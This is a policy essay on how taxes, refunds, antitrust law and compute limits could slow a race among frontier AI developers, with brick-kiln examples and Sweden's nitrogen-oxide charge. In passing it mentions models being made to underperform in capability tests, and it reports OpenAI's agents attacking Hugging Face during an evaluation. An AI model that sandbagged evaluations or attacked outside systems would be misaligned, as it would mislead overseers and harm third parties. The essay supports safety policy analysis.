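In Gan's model, each lab's compute stays the same when the number of labs changes. If a real developer gave up, its rivals would probably rent its chips and hire its staff. The brick example allows for this by using a fixed pool, and going from three owners to two there lowers the chance of disaster only from 25% to 21.4%. Losing a developer could therefore reduce the risk much less than Gan's table suggests.

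A fixed charge large enough to matter at the frontier would drive out whichever developer ran short of money first, so Google would outlast OpenAI and Anthropic regardless of their safety records. A government that wanted fewer developers would do better to choose which ones remain than to rely on a tax that favors the richest.

### What more developers are good for

None of these race models includes what customers pay. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that competition in AI is healthier than the short list of frontier firms suggests. They count three such firms, "maybe three and a half", but point to companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen that release models about as good as the frontier was six months earlier. Training such a model costs a fraction of what the original did, and many of them are free. Goldstein and Salib also argue that developers no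 longer depend on data from a huge user base, because models now learn mostly by practising in virtual environments that engineers build. A small lead in customers therefore shouldn't become unassailable.

If they are right, the industry won't shrink to one or two firms by itself, and keeping it small would take a law or a tax. A flat fee would first drive out the followers that keep prices down.

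Followers may also slow the leaders, because a developer gains less from being first if a cheap copy appears six months later. Labs in Gan's model do far less research when the prize is smaller, so a tax that kept followers out could speed up frontier development by making a lead worth more. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power is good because it pays for innovation. Someone who thinks frontier AI is moving too fast could accept that argument and want less market power for the same reason.

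But followers also spread the technology, and if most of the danger comes from misuse, the harm from their cheap models may outweigh the benefit of their effect on the race.

The number of developers also affects who holds power after the race. In Gan's model and in Armstrong's, a successful AI is equally good whoever owns it. But voters, courts and customers would have little leverage over a company that owned the only AI better than human scientists. With two or three owners, they would at least have an alternative. People who fear this kind of power more than an accident should want more developers than the race models recommend.

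Rivals can also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A lone developer's claims about its own model would be harder to judge, and staff who disagreed with its safety decisions would have no comparable employer to move to.

### Publishing everything instead

Gan finds that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they published everything immediately. This holds for any number of labs, so immediate publication offers a way to have many developers without the race. With N labs, each lab's research moves the shared frontier by one Nth of what a joint effort would. The hazard it adds and the time it saves shrink in the same proportion, so N drops out of the calculation, and ten publishing labs would go no faster than two.

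Even a three-month delay in publishing its findings would leave a lab with a three-month lead, which improves its odds against each rival by about 25% in Gan's main case. Gan also assumes that labs have their compute whatever happens, but real investors pay for a lead and would be unlikely to put hundreds of billions of dollars into findings that rivals could read the same day. Immediate publication might slow the race mostly by cutting off its funding.

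In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. If they learn how strong their rivals are, they can work out when cutting corners is worthwhile, but they don't gain the rivals' abilities. In Gan's model, developers share the findings themselves, so nobody has a lead to protect. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also benefit from seeing each other's progress, because they can respond when a rival speeds up, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. A government that made developers report their capabilities without sharing them would be assuming that the race works as Fudenberg and Koh describe.

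### What antitrust law allows

American law makes it hard for developers to reduce their number by merging. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Regulators measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and takes the total above 1,800. Three equal developers already score 3,333, and a merger of two of them would add 2,222.

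Courts allow a merger they would otherwise block if the company being bought is about to fail and has no less harmful buyer. A tax that pushed a weak developer to the edge of bankruptcy could therefore make such a merger legal.

Agreements to slow down can conflict with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts treat agreements such as price fixing as illegal in themselves, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the rule of reason. A Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as a hard case. To work, a pause must specify details such as what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. But the more detail it has, the more it looks like competitors agreeing on when to bring products to market, which antitrust law might condemn, according to another Lawfare article.

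Even sharing safety information carries some antitrust risk. ProMarket argues that an alliance of large companies formed to exchange sensitive information and best practices could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits them to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns even though the accord doesn't limit the speed of development.

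Developers can't easily find out in advance whether cooperating would be legal. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which Just Security says added to the uncertainty. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies register joint research and reduce their legal exposure, but Just Security considers it a poor fit for quick, informal cooperation between labs. Getting an opinion from the agencies often takes months. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wants the agencies to presume that genuine AI research ventures help competition if they stick to work such as research, testing and validation. That would protect joint safety tests but do little for a pause, because the purpose of a pause is to do less research.

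Gan suggests that the law should treat agreements on the pace of research and on safety differently from agreements on prices or output. The distinction makes sense, since a slower lab in Gan's model has more compute to serve its customers. But the model has no prices, and Gan accepts that it can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Developers with market power would have a commercial reason to favor a pause, because they could earn longer from their existing models.

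Developers may not need an agreement to slow down together. In *Brooke Group*, a 1993 case about cigarettes, the Supreme Court said that firms in a concentrated market do not break the law merely by watching and matching each other's prices. Matching a rival's pause might be lawful on the same reasoning, though no court has ruled on it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep pace with safety this way, each slowing because the other does. A court could still find a hidden agreement if the chief executives had announced in advance what they would do.

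Companies don't risk breaking antitrust law by paying a tax or by asking for one. The Supreme Court has long protected companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could get into legal trouble for agreeing to train more slowly, but not for jointly asking Congress to impose a licence fee that no smaller rival could afford.

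## Refunded taxes, risk-rated taxes and direct limits on speed

When a corrective tax shrinks sales that market power already holds down, the government can offset the loss by refunding the revenue. For example, it can tax firms' smoke and return the money in proportion to each firm's sales. A firm still saves money by cutting its smoke, but the refund lowers its cost per sale, so prices rise less.

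### What a refund does for output

Suppose that each pallet from the three Cournot kilns with no fixed costs causes $30 of smoke damage, and that a filter costing $5 a pallet halves the smoke. Without a tax, no kiln fits the filter, and welfare is $1,200 a day. A smoke tax of $30 on an unfiltered pallet and $15 on a filtered one makes all three fit it. The price rises from $40 to $55, sales fall from 60 pallets to 45, and welfare is $1,687.50. If the town refunds the whole tax in proportion to sales, each kiln pays $15 a pallet and gets $15 back. The kilns keep their filters and sell about 56 pallets, and welfare is $1,793, close to the best possible $1,800.

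Gersbach and Requate (2004, *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*) showed that such a scheme can reach the best outcome and pay for itself if firms are alike and the marginal damage from pollution exceeds the distortion from market power. The example falls slightly short of the second condition because a filtered pallet does $15 of damage, while the kilns' markup at the best output would be $20, so even a full refund is too small.

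Refunds do harm when firms have no market power. With many small kilns, the $30 tax alone gives the best result, 60 pallets sold at $40 each. A refund would cut the price to $25, and builders would buy 15 more pallets, each worth less to them than its full cost.

Refunds also work less well when one firm pays much of the tax. A kiln that cuts its smoke reduces the total the town refunds, and with three equal kilns it bears a third of that loss. The $30 tax therefore rewards cleaning as if it were $20, and some filters that would pay for themselves under the plain tax would not under the refunded one. A monopolist would get all its money back, so the tax would give it no reason to clean up. This problem would be much larger with three leading AI developers than with a few hundred power stations.

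### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

Sweden has refunded a pollution charge this way since 1992. The charge falls on nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that acidify lakes and damage lungs, and applies to boilers, gas turbines and engines that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the Swedish environmental agency's yearly account, reports that the 288 plants owed about 573 million kronor for 2024, at 50 kronor a kilogram. The agency kept 11 million for its costs and returned about 561 million, or 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. A unit that emitted 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour gained 3.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, while one that emitted 0.3 kilograms lost 6.39. Overall, 113 units received more than they paid and 302 received less.

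Emissions per unit of energy have fallen by about 57% since the charge began. Most of the fall came before the 2010s, and emissions per unit were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2014. The charge has stayed at 50 kronor since 2008, so inflation has weakened it, which may partly explain the lack of recent progress. Emission permits and changes of fuel may also have contributed to the overall improvement. Still, Naturvårdsverket points out that emissions from industrial processes outside the scheme fell by only about 18% after 1990, while those from industrial combustion halved. *Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (2014) found that plants were more likely to adopt a technology that saved them more on the charge, but only if it cleaned the gases after combustion.

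Total emissions fell much less than emissions per unit of energy. From 2000 to 2024, emissions within the scheme dropped by 10% while the energy produced rose by 27%, partly because more units joined. This is the intended result, since the refund is meant to protect output. A refunded tax on AI would likewise make each unit of AI work safer without doing much to limit the total amount of work.

### Refunds when market share is the prize

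A refund by market share does much worse in a race, because it adds to what the winner gets. In the earlier example, three owners compete for a $90 million patent, and each does $20 million of research without a tax and $10 million under a 100% tax. If the town refunds the tax by sales, and the winner makes all the sales, the winner gets the whole refund. An owner's chance of winning equals his share of the research, which is also his share of the tax. On average he gets back what he paid, so he does $20 million of research again, whatever the tax rate.

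| Use of the revenue from a 100% research tax | Research by each owner | Safety spending by each owner |
|---|---|---|
| The town keeps it | $10 million | $0 |
| Refund by market share | $20 million | $0 |
| Equal refunds | $12 million | $0 |
| Refund by share of safety spending | $12 million | $8 million |

The last row is the most promising for AI. Each owner spends on safety to win a larger refund, so the tax creates a contest alongside the race that does some good. But officials would have to tell safety work from capability work, as they would under an exemption for safety compute.

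Developers compete for more than current market share, so in practice a refund based on sales would only partly undo a tax on training. But customers tend to move to the best model, so a developer that expects a refund on every sale has more reason to build it.

### Charging by danger

A risk-rated tax addresses the composition effect by setting each developer's rate according to how dangerous its work is. In the earlier example, the careless owner's research was four times as dangerous as the careful owner's. The table compares a uniform tax with rates that differ by owner.

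| Tax on research | Careful owner's research | Careless owner's research | Houses burned, if harm follows effort | Expected danger, if it depends on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on both | $16.7 million | $16.7 million | 83 | 2.5 |
| 20% on the careful owner, 80% on the careless one | $20 million | $13.3 million | 73 | 2.2 |
| The same rates, assigned the wrong way round | $13.3 million | $20 million | 93 | 2.8 |

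All three taxes cut total research to $33.3 million, so their results differ only because of who does the research. Under the risk-rated tax, the careless owner could also lower his rate from 80% to 20% by becoming as careful as his rival, whereas he cannot change a uniform rate.

The town doesn't need exact risk weights. Ranking the owners correctly by risk saves ten houses compared with the uniform tax, and ranking them in the wrong order loses ten more. A town that ranked them correctly more often than not would therefore do better on average with different rates.

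Gan's model gives an idea of what a regulator of AI developers would have to measure. Its monthly hazard is

(h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the developer's best model, and S is the developer's stock of safety knowledge. A risk-rated tax would need a monthly charge for having that model in use (the first term) and a charge on each gain in capability (the second), both discounted for safety knowledge. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so it should cut both rates by the same proportion.

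Capability is the easiest of these to measure, although developers can hide a model or make it underperform in tests. Safety knowledge is much harder to measure, and the Future of Life Institute's grades are a poor guide to it. A tax office that revised its rates once a year could also miss the most dangerous part of the race. On Gan's full-speed path, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the labs cross in the last three of eighteen months.

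Sweden's *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (Swedish Code of Statutes, 1990) charges a plant without approved measuring equipment as if it emitted 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per megajoule of fuel. That is at least five times the average plant's emissions, so almost any plant saves money by measuring. A risk-rated tax could likewise charge a developer the highest rate until it let inspectors in, but it still couldn't reach a developer outside the country.

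### Developers who disagree with the regulator about risk

A harder problem is that a developer may honestly think its model is safe when the regulator doesn't. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that corrective taxes fail for this reason and that a rule about testing and approval succeeds.

Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI system to everybody or test it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also exposes the public to more harm. In the second period, the developer sells the system to everybody or withdraws it.

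Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to its customers, and the developer can charge them all of it. A disaster would cost other people $100 billion. The regulator puts the chance at 20% and the developer at 5%. (These numbers are not from the paper.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs would be ideal if both agreed about the risk. Here the developer expects to pay only $5 billion, so it releases a model that the regulator expects to do $20 billion of harm.
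2. A tax set in advance at the regulator's own estimate, $20 billion, stops the release. If a disaster would also hurt the developer, the right tax depends on how much harm the developer expects to suffer itself, which the regulator can't see.
3. Even a tax set in advance gets the trial wrong. An optimistic developer is more confident that the results will let it sell the model, so it values the trial more and runs too large a one. If doubling the chance of learning something takes four times as many users, a developer that expects twice the regulator's gain from a trial will choose one four times too large.
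4. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what each developer believed. Asking doesn't help, because a developer that claims to be pessimistic pays less.
5. One tax rate for all developers can only suit the average belief, so some trials are too large and others too small.

A limit on the size of the trial avoids the problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and ignores most of the harm to others, so each wants a trial at least as large as the best one. A limit set at the best size therefore binds all of them, whatever they believe. After the trial, the regulator either approves the model for everybody or orders it withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this policy achieves the social optimum as the regulator sees it.

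The limits on users still work in both periods under limited liability, where a tax can never exceed a developer's sales revenue. In that case, a tax on actual harm fails in both periods, and a tax on expected harm works only in the second.

How far the result applies to frontier AI depends on the model's assumptions:

- **There is one developer.** Nobody is racing, so the model can't show what happens when a trial lets a rival get ahead.
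- **Harm comes from users.** It rises with the number of people who have the model, and a tiny trial does little damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release to customers.
- **A release is reversible.** If it isn't, as with published weights, the trial has no value and the rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid.
- **Everyone sees the test results.** A developer that could hide bad results would weaken the second stage.
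- **Developers are no more worried than the regulator.** An upper limit does nothing to make a pessimistic developer run a trial that is large enough. Some AI executives sound more worried than the present American government, and a government that sees little danger would set loose limits or none.
- **Taxes rise in proportion to users.** Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax with a sharp jump, which confiscates revenue when a developer departs from the best choice, would do as well as the rule.

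Given the last point, the claim is only that smooth taxes fail. A tax that jumps to 100% of revenue at a certain number of users is effectively a limit on users.

Disagreement about risk also matters less for a tax on speed. In Gan's main case, the tax that would bring racing labs to the common pace was about 2.67% of a lab's stake for each month of earlier arrival. A lab that saw no danger would need a tax of 2.75%. (This calculation is in neither paper.) The two rates are close because the tax mostly cancels the gain from taking business from rivals, and a lab's view of the danger doesn't change that gain.

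### Prices against quantities

A government that wants less of something can set a price and let the quantity adjust, or set the quantity and let the price adjust. If it knows exactly how firms will respond, both approaches have the same result. In 1974, Martin Weitzman showed how to tell which is better when the government doesn't know this.

Suppose the town has competing kilns again, but nobody knows how many bricks builders will want. If bricks were free, builders would take either 80 or 120 pallets, with equal probability. The town must choose in advance between a $30 tax on each pallet and a limit of 50 pallets a day. The table shows how far each policy falls short, on average, of the best the town could do if it knew the demand.

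| Damage from smoke | Average daily loss with the tax | Average daily loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for every pallet | $0 | $200 |
| None for the first 30 pallets, then $1.50 more for each pallet than for the one before | $180 | $80 |

When every pallet does the same damage, the tax is perfect, because builders buy exactly the pallets that are worth their full cost, whether that means 30 or 70. When the damage climbs steeply, 70 pallets is a disaster and 30 is needlessly few, so it is better to fix the number near the middle. Weitzman's formula for the tax's advantage is

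s²(c − b) / (2c²)

where s is the typical error in predicting demand (20 pallets at a given price, or equivalently $20 at a given quantity), c is how steeply the value of another unit falls, and b is how steeply its harm rises. In the town c is 1, so the advantage is $200 when b is 0 and −$100 when b is 1.5. Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't appear in the formula. If it has nothing to do with demand, it spoils a tax and a limit equally, so ignorance about the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't a reason to prefer either.

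Gan's race falls clearly on the side of the limit. When the three labs move together, another month's head start is worth 2.75% of a stake to each of them, whatever the pace, so the value of speed is flat. The hazard that a month's delay removes rises steeply with speed, from 0.25% at the common pace to 8.3% at racing speed. Small mistakes in a levy therefore have large effects. (The figures below follow from Gan's conditions but are not in the paper.)

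| Levy for each month of earlier arrival | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2.67% of a lab's stake | 69 months | 6% |
| 2.5% | 55 months | 12% |
| 1.83% | 37 months | 33% |

Errors matter much less when the regulator instead limits the share of compute that each lab may use for capability research. If the regulator set the limit at twice the best level, the takeoff period would shorten only from 69 to 63 months, and the chance of catastrophe would stay below 12%.

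The usual argument for a tax over a limit is that no official could work out which of thousands of polluters can clean up cheaply. Under a tax, each polluter decides how much to cut, and those that can do so cheaply cut the most. This advantage is small with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, because a regulator could place inspectors at each one, learn how it uses its compute and set it an individual limit. But the developers would get to know the regulator just as well, and a handful of rich companies bargaining separately with one agency might well persuade it to set generous limits.

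Tradable permits, which would let developers buy and sell shares of a total limit, would restore some of the sorting. But a leader could buy up permits to stop its rivals from training. Because there would be so few traders, fixed limits may be safer.

### An accord that audits but doesn't slow

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 neither puts a price on the speed of AI development nor limits it. Each signatory promises internal controls over its models, a team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but the accord sets no penalties.

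Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because it does not change what a lab gains by arriving first. In the main case, the labs still put half of their compute into capability research. Audits might push them to do more safety work, so Gan tests a case in which every lab must raise its safety share from 5% of compute to 25%. The racing labs would then raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

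Making safety research more productive has a similar result. If labs learned 25% more from it each month, the danger would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed. But the labs would respond by going faster, so the danger would end up at 66%.

The 75% research share is unrealistically high. Together with 25% for safety, it leaves no compute for customers, which labs in the model would accept only because their decisions ignore customer revenue. A real developer needs that revenue, so it would probably speed up less, and more safety work would reduce the danger further than Gan's figures suggest. Gan also leaves out the audits' possible effects. An auditor that found a dangerous flaw could lead a board to stop a release, as a regulator would in the second stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' rule, but under the accord the decision belongs to the company.

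Speed matters much more than safety work in this model. If the labs already follow the common rule, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 5.8% to 4.1%.

### What a tax still does under a limit

A limit does not raise the revenue that a tax would, and it lacks some of a tax's incentives. If the town restricts the competing kilns to 50 pallets a day, the price rises to $50, the same as under a $30 tax. But the $1,500 a day that the treasury would have collected goes to the kilns, which earn $30 on every pallet. Developers under a limit on training might similarly earn more from the models they already have, and the public might reasonably ask why a safety rule should make them richer. Auctioning the right to train would recover the money, as a tax would.

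A tax also applies below the limit. A limit alone gives a developer allowed 1,000 units of training compute no reason to stop at 900, however dangerous the last 100 are, while a tax makes it pay for each one. This matters most when the regulator has set the limit too high, which is likely if developers have bargained over it or the danger has grown since. The limit still restrains developers if the tax is so low that funders simply pay it.

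Sweden added its charge to a system of permits that restrict what each plant may emit. The AI equivalent would be a firm limit on the most dangerous training, with a tax on compute below that limit. The Swedish refund would be better left out, at least if developers received it in proportion to their sales.
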